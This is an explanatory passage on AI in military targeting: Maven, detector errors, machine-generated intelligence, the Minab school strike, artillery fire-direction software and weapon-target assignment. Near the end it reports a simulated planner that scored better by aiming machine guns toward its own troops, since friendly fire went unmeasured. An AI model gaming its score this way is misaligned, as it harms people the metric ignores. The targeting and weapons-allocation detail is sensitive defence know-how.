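Fog is a problem for any ordinary camera. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) includes a test of an older detector on a simulated vehicle with normal paint. On a scale that combines precision and recall, the detector scored between 90 and 94 per cent at noon, sunset and night and in rain, but 79 per cent in fog. The paper is mainly about designing paint patterns that exploit the detector's weaknesses, which is more worrying for a targeting staff because an enemy who obtains a model, or can guess how it works, can prepare against it.

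Traditional camouflage causes a different kind of error, in which the system finds a vehicle but mistakes its type. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested recognition of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral covers, which also disguise a vehicle outside visible light. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to find, though finding them from a satellite would be much harder. Similar types were difficult to tell apart once the camouflage covered their distinctive parts. The test set included both the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, and a headquarters that confuses those two may fire on its own side.

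Decoys are a good reason to combine sensors. A plastic tank may look right in a photograph, but plastic and metal heat up, cool down and reflect polarised light differently. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses these differences to train and test detectors on 3,726 image samples of metal and plastic tanks, metal and plastic missile vehicles, and jeeps. The enemy can respond by putting a heater in the decoy, and the best clue may then be that no tracks lead to the tank and nobody refuels it.

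Real photographs of enemy vehicles in bad weather are scarce, so researchers create artificial ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses an image generator to place vehicles in snow, dust storms and fog, and to imitate blurred or low-resolution footage. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, built greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured datasets for testing detection from drones. Such images make detectors easier to train and test, but a detector that works in artificial snow may not work as well in real snow.

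Retraining in the field may help more. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops train a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. Each new model needs testing, and a unit in battle may not have enough labelled images left over from training to test it properly.

### What language models added

Large language models entered Maven later, through a partnership that Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024. Manson says that they speed up the work around computer vision but do not find targets that way themselves. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. In the river battle, a model might report that the same eight lorries return to the same farm every second night, a pattern an analyst could also find given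 a few days.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's figures that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The fivefold gain comes from an unnamed NGA official, who said it was on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In the war with Iran, US forces used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, quoted by Breaking Defense. That is an average of about 340 a day, although they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. "Process" is vague, but the 5,000 is better read as the system's daily capacity than as the number of targets US forces strike, and it doesn't show how many of those targets were correct.

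Language models can also make earlier mistakes harder to see. A model that summarises detections works from the labels, so if the detector has called a milk lorry a fuel lorry, the summary will repeat the error. At the earlier example's 15 per cent precision, and with no analyst to clean up the marks first, the pattern at the farm might well be milk deliveries. A fluent paragraph about enemy resupply looks more trustworthy than 585 yellow boxes. Manson warns that staff are losing the ability to cross-check at this pace, and mentions a targeter who kept clicking "accept".

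### Intelligence reports without human hands

In most of this pipeline, a person is supposed to accept the machine's result before anyone acts on it. NGA has dropped that requirement for some of the intelligence it sends to commanders and possibly the President. At a conference in June 2025, Whitworth said the agency now puts a standard label on these products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label is a warning that "what you are looking at has not been touched by human hands", as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him.

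The label also shows whether the software interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. An agency spokesperson said that software fills in these details too. Whitworth argued that the label lets readers judge the risk and ask further questions, and added that targeting is one of the fields where a human may need to double-check.

The label is a sensible precaution, but it helps only readers who see it. If a planner copies a location from a machine-generated report into a spreadsheet of candidate targets, the next reader may assume that an analyst confirmed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had worried similarly about weather forecasts that a system imports automatically. To prevent such mistakes, the label would have to stay with each fact all the way into the target file.

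NGA also buys detections from Maxar. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract for detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. Processing is automated from image collection to delivery, and Maxar must deliver within hours of taking the images. Another company helps validate the models, but this does not mean that a person checks each detection.

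### Checking the damage

After a strike, analysts can use the same methods to look for changes. Software compares images from before and after, and marks burnt tanks, collapsed roofs or craters. Markham said that NGA's tools for detecting change, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work, though that figure covers much more than damage assessment. Maven has a component for battle damage assessment, according to Defense One (2026).

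Some of the clearest public results come from civilian work on unexploded shells in Ukraine. Duncan, a researcher at the University of Maryland, trained a model to find artillery craters in commercial satellite images. Duncan told the university's magazine Terp that a person could label craters by hand, but not easily across 40,000 square kilometres. The university's *Researchers Use Deep Learning, VHR Satellite Imagery to Map Artillery Craters* shows correct detections on bare soil and green ground. A presentation published by the National Academies reports 1.21 million craters in 81,000 fields, averaging 15 per field with a median of 3, so a minority of fields received most of the shelling.

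That is very useful for deciding which fields to clear first. For a targeting staff, it covers only physical damage, the first level of assessment. Modern War Institute notes that to "destroy" a target, in the army's sense, means leaving it unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission, and counting craters cannot establish that.

Errors in damage assessment carry over into the next plan. If software wrongly reports a launcher destroyed, nobody will look for it, and if it wrongly reports the launcher intact, the staff may send aircraft to bomb a wreck. If the same model both finds targets and assesses damage, it may also repeat its own errors. A model that classified a plastic decoy as a real launcher before the strike may well report a real launcher destroyed afterwards, and the staff will then believe the enemy has one fewer launcher than it does.

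## Building and checking the target file

Before anyone may plan a strike on a candidate target, the staff need a file that sets out what the place is, what it does for the enemy and what an attack would achieve. Most people who handle the target afterwards read the file without looking at the place itself, so one error can spread through a whole headquarters.

### From enemy system to file

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, analysts divide the enemy into four levels. For example, an armoured division's fuel supply is a target system, and storage is one component of it. A fuel depot is a target, and its tanks, pump house and railway siding are target elements. At each level, the analysts ask what the enemy would lose without a part and how soon the enemy could replace it. Losing the pump house would matter less if the depot had a mobile pump in the shed next door.

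The analysts' work here is mostly prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because they are estimating what would happen to the division's fuel. People use judgement when they choose to study fuel before ammunition or bridges, and when they decide that the depot matters enough to need a file.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. To open a target file, an analyst enters the site's coordinates, a description, images, the points to aim at and a code for the site's function. The function code needs particular care. If an analyst codes a warehouse as a naval facility, every later search for naval facilities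 will return it, and whoever reads the results will think it is one.

Analysts also have to decide how far the target extends. One target number may cover a compound of twenty buildings, and someone who confirms that the compound is still military may not have looked at each building.

Records go out of date as the places they describe change. A bridge will probably still be a bridge in ten years, but an army can sell a barracks or move out of an office. Somebody has to notice the change, but correcting the record then takes only a minute.

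### Vetting, validation and the no-strike list

Vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate. For the depot, the vetter compares the coordinates with the images, checks whether the site still stores fuel, and looks at the date of the newest evidence. These are questions of fact, but how much evidence is enough is a judgement that should depend on what is nearby. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that US doctrine makes vetting optional. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

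Validation requires more judgement, because the operations staff and the lawyers must decide whether striking the depot is lawful, permitted and useful. They depend on the vetter for their facts. A lawyer who is wrongly told that a building is an enemy naval facility can reason soundly and will still conclude that it is a lawful target.

Checking the no-strike list is almost entirely record-keeping. A staff member or a program compares the target's position with the protected places on the list. The comparison finds only places that somebody has already entered, so if nobody has entered a village's school, the result is the same as if the village had no school.

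After nomination, a commander approves the target, usually at three-star level in US operations. Reviewers check the targets a final time in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly use computer vision to compare recent and older images of the site.

The value of having several reviewers depends on where each one gets the facts. Suppose a vetter, a lawyer, a planner and a final reviewer would each miss a wrongly listed building 20 per cent of the time. If all four looked at fresh evidence independently, they would all miss it about once in 600 cases. If only the vetter looked at fresh evidence and the other three read the vetter's conclusion, all four would miss it once in five. If nobody looked at fresh evidence, they would miss it every time, and so would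 a fifth reviewer who saw none either.

### One record in place of many

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example of the building on yesterday's spreadsheet describes a version-control error, which software is very good at preventing. With one shared record, a correction reaches everyone at once, and the system can log who changed which field and when, and repeat the no-strike comparison after every change. If an analyst adds a school at noon, the system can automatically alert the planners of every approved strike within a set distance a minute later.

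Software can also find target files that may be wrong or out of date. It can list files that nobody has reviewed for two years, or look for new fences and entrances in satellite images. A vision model could describe each building in a new image, and the software could flag files whose function code doesn't match the description. Some targeting experts would like software to compare files automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

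Language models are well suited to drafting the target file. In Maven, models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents, which could spare an analyst hours of copying from reports into fields. A draft is safest if it gives the source and date of every fact. Without them, a paragraph that combines last week's radar image with a ten-year-old description will seem equally current throughout.

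The main US target database falls far short of this. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. It also reports that the intended successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), uses AI and is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, The Decoder reports, and in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system in 2020.

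Replacing all this with one modern record would be worth doing, but the new record would still contain any mistakes people copied into it, and could make some of them harder to spot. If two spreadsheets disagree about a building, somebody may call to ask which is right. Nobody has a reason to call once everyone sees the same entry, with a number, precise coordinates and a history of past reviews, and only evidence from outside the record can then show that the entry is wrong.

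### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bombing had already begun elsewhere, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

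The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by early December, although members of both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force it to. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account comes from officials who took part in the inquiry and spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. An investigator from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted findings in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest.

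The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. The chronology below combines the officials' accounts with satellite images described in the Los Angeles Times, The New York Times (2026) and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026). Harici is a Turkish site, and its article summarizes CNN's reporting.

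| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the naval compound | Military classification (its exact date is unpublished) |
| By 2016 | A fence separates the building from the base, and it has its own entrance | No correction |
| 2017–2018 | Walls are complete; a football pitch, play markings and bright paint are visible | No correction |
| 2019 | The school is open | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the official database |
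| 2019–2025 | Dozens of children are visible in the yard in a December 2025 image | Several more reviews of the building, but no correction |
| February 2026 | Pupils are at school on a Saturday, a school day in Iran | Maven recommends the site for the first day; commanders approve it |

The analyst's 2019 remarks are not public. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says they described changes at the site and may or may not have included the word "school". The remarks never reached a commander. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the site "continued to be revalidated" as a military target in the following years.

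Nobody has explained publicly how people could review the building repeatedly without correcting the record. *Oops we did it again*, a commentary written without access to the inquiry, guesses that one rectangle covered the whole compound and that reviewers marked it "no change". This fits the published facts. A reviewer who checked only whether the naval base was still there would correctly answer yes and leave the building's record uncorrected.

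Old imagery was only part of the problem. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The walls had been complete for two years by then, and an image from 2018 already showed the pitch and the play markings. If the date is right and the picture was reasonably sharp, the school was visible in the imagery the planners had.

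### The last days before the strike

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to finalise targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command. The DIA had historically paid the navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, so the agency's records on it were a poor basis for a sudden campaign.

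Analysts tried to update thousands of files and could not finish. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that they began with mobile targets and those that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites until later. That order was reasonable if the aim was to hit missile launchers before they moved, but the use of a fixed building can change while its coordinates stay accurate.

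Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that records needed checking before use. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The staff had kept a human in the loop, since a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list.

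The Minab record went into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended the site for the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a feature that may help explain this: commanders can have Maven generate target lists by type and rank them by importance. A record with a Revolutionary Guard classification would fit a list of Revolutionary Guard sites. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how they served the operation's objectives. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that much of this work now took several minutes.

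Nobody from the civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, but the Pentagon had cut most of that staff and planners did not involve the rest. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the building.

### The dispute over AI's part

Early suspicion fell on AI because US forces were using Maven and Claude throughout the campaign. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. People had missed both changes in the images and publicly available information about the school, a mistake Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make.

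The later account from inside the inquiry gives AI a larger role. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why personnel had expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often form their own understanding of what the software does, which may differ from what the contract says.

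These accounts mostly address different questions. The wrong entry was years old and came from people, so AI did not cause it. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, another outside commentary, suggests that the building had sat for years in an old war plan. A well-known earlier error happened without AI in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens.

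Maven is relevant to the narrower question of why nobody caught the old entry in February. If staff believed that the software was checking the age and consistency of the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, since they were trusting a check that the software may never have performed. It also fails the test of information from the earlier discussion of judgement, because the people approving the target did not know what their tool had left out.

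The officials say staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale data, while CNN reports that the databases did contain warnings and senior commanders went ahead regardless. Both accounts could be true if the commanders saw warnings that other staff did not, or if the warnings were lost when the records went into Maven. The second possibility would be a serious design fault, similar to losing the "machine-generated" label when somebody copies a location into a spreadsheet. The published accounts do not settle the matter. All the parties also have something to protect, since blaming the software helps the officers who approved the strike, and blaming the data helps the company that sells the software.

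On the evidence so far, AI was at most a contributing cause. People may have trusted it too much, and it may have helped put the target on the list faster. The bad record and the decision to proceed despite the warnings seem more important. If the report confirms that the warnings never appeared in Maven, the software would be more to blame.

An attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, according to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of customary law. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do so in Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, the Hindustan Times reports. The finding is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

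Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, notes that platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use and include functions to flag how recent the data are. Bo argues that if planners used old data and did not set those functions properly, this would itself breach the duty to take precautions. When Bo wrote this in March, it was unclear whether Maven had played any part in the strike.

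### What would have caught the error

A search of public sources was probably the easiest check available. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings. Software is much better suited to this search than a person because it can check every target on the list, every night, in Persian. It should not remove targets on its own, because an enemy could protect a missile store by listing it online as a kindergarten. A person would have to review each match, but for Minab this would have required opening only one image, which showed a football pitch.

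Image comparison is less certain to have worked, because the result depends on which older image the program uses. Comparing an image from 2013 with one from 2026 would have shown a new wall, new entrances and a playground, but comparing 2019 with 2026 might have shown almost nothing, because the building was already a school by 2019. Asking a vision model to describe each building, without showing it an older image or the existing record, avoids this problem. A careful analyst could do the same, but there were thousands of files and few days to check them.

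A software link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have put the 2019 note in front of the next reviewer, but it would not have made anyone act on it. Each record is supposed to have a responsible agency, yet a person familiar with the process could say only that this one probably belonged to either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target, and for anyone to review the target afterwards. A useful procedure would send the concern to a named person and suspend the target until that person had answered it.

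Mistakes that follow a warning about old data are especially hard to blame entirely on either people or machines, because the warning was apparently right but may have been easy to ignore. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, ten of which have become civilian, and 600 files carry an age warning, including nine of those ten. Only 1.5 per cent of the warnings point to a wrong target, so an officer who has opened fifty of them will probably have found at most one mistake. Now suppose that software compares the files with fresh images and public maps, and flags 60 files, including eight of the ten. About one warning in eight is then right, and people are more likely to take the next one seriously.

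The age warnings would still have been worth following up. At twenty minutes a file, 600 files take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. Vetting a difficult site takes longer, but the first look only has to separate the sites that are obviously unchanged from those that need more work. There is no public information on whether Central Command could have found those analysts in time. It could also have delayed strikes on the unchecked fixed sites until the second or third day, since a site such as a naval office would not have moved.

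Palantir has since built something close to the better kind of alert. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Maven can now recheck the underlying intelligence for factors that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it has already caught some anomalies. No published figures show how many it misses. Staff who once expected this check from Maven without good reason now have a better reason to expect it, and may check less themselves.

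A machine was better placed than a person to notice that the building was a school, mainly because it could have looked at every file. Deciding what to do with an unverified target was a person's job, since it meant weighing a delay against the chance of killing civilians. In Minab, the people with the authority to wait did not do so, even though a person had noticed the changes and a machine had flagged the old data.

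The military has also been slow to learn from the error. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, the third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources complained that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned, while other commanders were still launching strikes from the same databases.

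Those databases may contain other schools. Checking a random sample of files against fresh images would help estimate how many, but it is a poor way to make a particular list safe. If five of 1,000 targets were schools and reviewers checked 200 at random, they would have about a one in three chance of finding none of the schools.

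## Ranking targets and assigning weapons

On most days of a large campaign, a force has more approved targets than weapons to strike them. Its staff have to decide which targets matter most, and which gun, missile or aircraft to use on each. Much of that work is arithmetic, and armies began using computers for it decades before current AI.

### From firing tables to AFATDS

Gunners must calculate their aim to hit a target they cannot see. A shell's path depends on the barrel's elevation, the propellant charge, the wind and the air temperature, and for a long time gunners used printed tables to account for these. During the Second World War the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to produce the tables faster. By the 1960s the Army's fire direction centres had a field computer that worked out the bearing and elevation for each mission. These calculations are pure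 prediction and don't depend on a commander's preferences.

With TACFIRE, which the Army brought into service around 1980, observers sent their requests as digital messages, and the computer recommended which batteries should fire and how many rounds, within limits that commanders had entered. The Army and Marine Corps have used its successor, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), since the 1990s. Maven now sends approved targets to AFATDS.

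AFATDS ranks requests for fire using weights that the staff enter beforehand on the commander's behalf, for factors such as the type of target and the unit asking. Changing these weights can change which target is fired on first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rocket launcher scores 100 for target type and a mortar 60, while a request from the battalion leading the attack scores 100 and one from any other battalion 30. If target type counts for 60 per cent of the total and the requesting unit for the rest, a mortar reported by the leading battalion gets 76 points and a launcher reported by another battalion gets 72, so the guns fire at the mortar first. If target type counts for 70 per cent, the launcher comes first, by 79 points to 72.

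The system then proposes a unit that is in range, free and supplied with suitable ammunition. Staff can set which missions stop for an operator's review. Those missions are semi-automated, while for the rest the choice of firing unit is fully automated, under rules that somebody wrote before the battle. Such rules work as long as the battle resembles the one the staff expected. For example, if another battalion takes over the attack at noon, the weights are wrong until somebody changes them.

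### The weapon–target assignment problem

Rules of this kind deal with one request at a time. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have studied how to assign all the available weapons together. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the textbook version:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i, with every xᵢⱼ a whole number, zero or more.

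Here i is the index for weapon types and j is the index for targets. Vⱼ is the value of destroying target j. The probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j is pᵢⱼ, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that weapon. The planner chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type i to use on target j, and Wᵢ is the number of weapons of type i available. Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together".

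Multiplying a target's survival probabilities for each weapon sent against it gives the chance that it survives them all. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding up the results for all targets gives the total value expected to survive, which the best plan minimizes.

In an invented example, the enemy has a fuel depot worth 10 and a command post worth 6, and the attacker has two weapons, A and B. A destroys the depot with probability 0.8 and the command post with probability 0.6. B destroys either target with probability 0.5. If the attacker uses A on the depot and B on the command post, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5. The table gives the result for every way of using both weapons and shows what happens if the command post is worth more.

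| Plan | Command post worth 6 | Worth 20 | Worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on depot, B on command post | **5** | **12** | 22 |
| B on depot, A on command post | 7.4 | 13 | 21 |
| Both on depot | 7 | 21 | 41 |
| Both on command post | 11.2 | 14 | **18** |

If the command post is worth 40, the attacker should assign both weapons to it and leave the depot alone, even though the weapons themselves haven't changed. A computer can do this arithmetic far better than a person, but it can't calculate whether the command post is worth 6 or 40, because that depends on what the commander wants.

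### Why large cases are hard

With two weapons and two targets, there are four possible plans. With twenty different weapons and twenty targets, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all. Assigning weapons to targets is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

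The multiplication makes the problem hard. The benefit of sending B to the command post depends on whether A is going there too, so a planner cannot score each pairing separately. The problem is easy if each target can receive at most one weapon, because the scores then add up, or if all the weapons are identical. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) adds that when the number of targets is fixed, a computer can efficiently get as close to the best answer as the user likes.

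For other cases, a common shortcut is the maximum marginal return method, which *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes as greedy. It makes whichever single assignment removes the most surviving value, then repeats the calculation with what is left. If the command post is worth 40, the method sends A there first, removing 24, and then B, removing another 8, which is the best plan. If the command post is worth 20, it still sends A there first, because that removes 12 and sending A to the depot would remove only 8. It then sends B to the depot, where B removes more value than it would at the command post. Because the method never revises its first choice, it leaves a surviving value of 13, when the best plan leaves 12.

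Exact methods avoid this by ruling out many plans at once. If a computer has found a plan that leaves 12 and can show that every plan with both weapons on the same target leaves at least 14, it can discard all of those plans without examining them. Taking logarithms helps find such limits because it turns the multiplication into addition. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) then approximates the remaining curve with short straight lines, once from below and once from above. Standard software can solve both versions, and the true optimum lies between their results.

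In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues knew of no existing exact method for assigning weapons to targets that could handle even 20 of each. Their own exact method handled up to 80 of each, and their approximate method came very close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that can handle 10,000 of each on a laptop. An air tasking cycle deals with hundreds of targets, so size is no longer much of an obstacle to solving the textbook problem.

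### Where the values come from

Commanders approve a ranked list, which contains less information than the formula needs. In the example, the command post ranks above the depot whether it is worth 20 or 40, but the best plan depends on which value is used. Software that starts from a ranked list has to convert the ranks into numbers, and whoever writes that conversion is making part of the commander's judgement.

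Sending A to the depot and B to the command post is the best plan for any command-post value between 2 and about 26.7, so a commander does not need an exact figure. A staff could show the commander that range and ask whether the command post's value is above or below 26.7, which is much easier to judge than the value itself. They could also show the second-best plan and how much lower it scores.

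In a Modern War Institute article, a retired Army targeting officer supports using optimisation to pair weapons with targets, but regards methods that cannot explain their results as a legal liability, because commanders answer for the necessity and proportionality of a strike. An assignment program would partly answer this objection because it can show its calculations, although these do not justify the values someone entered.

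The formula also assumes that target values can be added together, which is often wrong. If an armoured division can cross a river by either of two bridges, destroying only one achieves almost nothing, while destroying both may stop the attack. If planners give each bridge half the total value, a plan that destroys one will score half as much as a plan that destroys both. They can avoid this by treating the pair as one target, but only if somebody has noticed that the value of destroying each bridge depends on the other.

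Planners can add conditions to the formula, and most of these require further judgements. Norkin points out that an average may not be enough when some targets have to be hit with near certainty, and adds a minimum probability of success for each. If the commander in the example insists on at least a 75 per cent chance of destroying the command post, both weapons must go there even when it is worth only 6, and the surviving value rises from 5 to 11.2. Another version adds a penalty for each weapon used. Sending B to a command post worth 6 removes 3 points of value, so if the staff set the penalty for B at 4 points, B is not used. The penalty is an estimate of how much the force will need the weapon later. A headquarters can also forbid the use of a particular weapon on a particular target, for instance because of the likely harm to civilians.

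Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the weapons fail independently. Under that assumption, ten weapons that each have an even chance of destroying a target will all fail about once in a thousand attempts. But if the coordinates in the target file are wrong one time in twenty, the target will survive at least that often, however many weapons the commander sends. The formula also does not test whether the file identifies the target correctly, so given the Minab record, it would have assigned missiles to the school just as it would to a real naval building.

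Firing in sequence can save ammunition. A salvo of three weapons, each with an even chance of destroying the target, succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. Firing them one by one and stopping after a hit gives the same chance but uses 1.75 weapons on average. This method, called shoot-look-shoot, needs time between shots and a reliable way to tell whether the last one hit, so errors in damage assessment make it less effective.

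Mammadov and colleagues want launchers to divide the targets among themselves without a central computer, which an enemy could destroy. Each launcher calculates how much surviving value its weapon would remove and sends this as a bid, and the network accepts all the bids that do not conflict. The design keeps radio messages to a minimum, because transmissions can reveal a launcher's position. The launchers have no information about each other's weapons and have in common only the identity and value of each target, so one badly chosen value would affect every launcher.

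### An automated fire support planner in simulation

The textbook problem leaves out movement and timing. Harder's doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Automated Battle Planning for Combat Models with Maneuver and Fire Support* (2017), addresses both with software that plans supporting fire for a simulated infantry attack. The fire comes from machine guns and rifles, not artillery or aircraft, so the results are more relevant to the method of planning than to the kind of strike discussed here.

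The planner extends the greedy method to account for time and terrain. It starts from a finished plan for the assault, finds every period in which an attacking unit is exposed to a particular defender, and estimates the expected casualties. It then evaluates sending each available unit to a position from which it can suppress a defender, meaning fire at the defender enough to reduce the return fire. It adds the task that lowers expected casualties most, recalculates and repeats. The estimates include the new risk to any unit it moves, such as a machine-gun squad.

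Harder tested it on three maps made from real American terrain, in attacks ranging from a platoon against a squad to a battalion against a company, and ran each scenario ten times. The baseline was a deliberately simple human plan that sent each machine-gun squad to one hand-picked position to fire at the nearest enemy. On average, the attackers cleared 38 per cent of their objectives with the simple plan and 78 per cent with the automated one. In the battalion attack, the figures were 16 and 84 per cent. Planning took less than a second for a platoon and a few minutes for a battalion.

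Those are large improvements over a weak opponent. Harder thought that a person with unlimited time could find better plans, and the simulated defenders never moved. Still, some plans resembled good tactics that nobody had programmed. For example, squads shifted their fire ahead of the advancing troops, and a squad that had taken one position often used it to support the next assault.

Other plans had machine guns firing straight towards their own side. The planner considered one threat at a time and did not check where friendly troops would be. It also kept guns firing at an objective until the assaulting squad was due to arrive, by which time the squad had often already crossed the line of fire. The simulation did not model casualties from friendly fire, so this mistake improved the score. Planners that optimise a score can cause harm that the score does not measure. Any infantry sergeant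 reviewing the plan would have spotted the problem, and Harder recommends careful human review while users learn how far to trust the software.

### Is an air strike like a parcel?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider allocation, in which air planners match aircraft to targets, ideally suited to automation. They compare bases to warehouses, weapons to packages and targets to delivery addresses, and note that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve such problems every day. But they think weaponeering and the detailed tactical planning of each mission still require experienced people.

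They expect automated allocation to produce a schedule in minutes, and the whole stage, with human review and corrections, to take perhaps a few hours instead of the 12 to 18 that an older Air Force study implies. Automation would also make late changes easier, because software can readily trace the effects of one change through hundreds of missions, which is tedious work for people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. The software should also weigh the number of changes against the benefit, or it may rearrange fifty missions for a tiny improvement.

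Parcel delivery is a harder problem than the comparison suggests. *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for a Truck-as-Hub Vehicle Routing Problem with Drones* (2026) compares a specialised method with a general-purpose solver on routes that combine lorries and drones. In medium-sized cases, both found about equally good routes on average, but only the specialised method could prove that its routes were the best possible. A delivery company would rarely need that proof, and an air force need not insist on it either, because a good plan ready in ten minutes is usually more useful than a perfect one ready the next day.

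The bigger difference is that military targets can shoot back. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that UPS does not deliver in contested areas, but reply that the Army is already paying for research on routing there. However, that research is about getting ammunition to the guns overland, not about flying aircraft past missile batteries.

In an air campaign, one mission can change the danger to all the others. Suppose six missions each have a 10 per cent chance of losing an aircraft, so the expected losses are 0.6 aircraft. A planner could instead send one of them against a radar, with a 70 per cent chance of destroying it, and success would cut the risk for the remaining five to 2 per cent each. Expected losses would then fall to 0.32, but one of the original targets would be left unstruck. Software can include this effect if somebody models it, but these percentages are guesses about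 an enemy who may switch the radar off, move it or set up a decoy.

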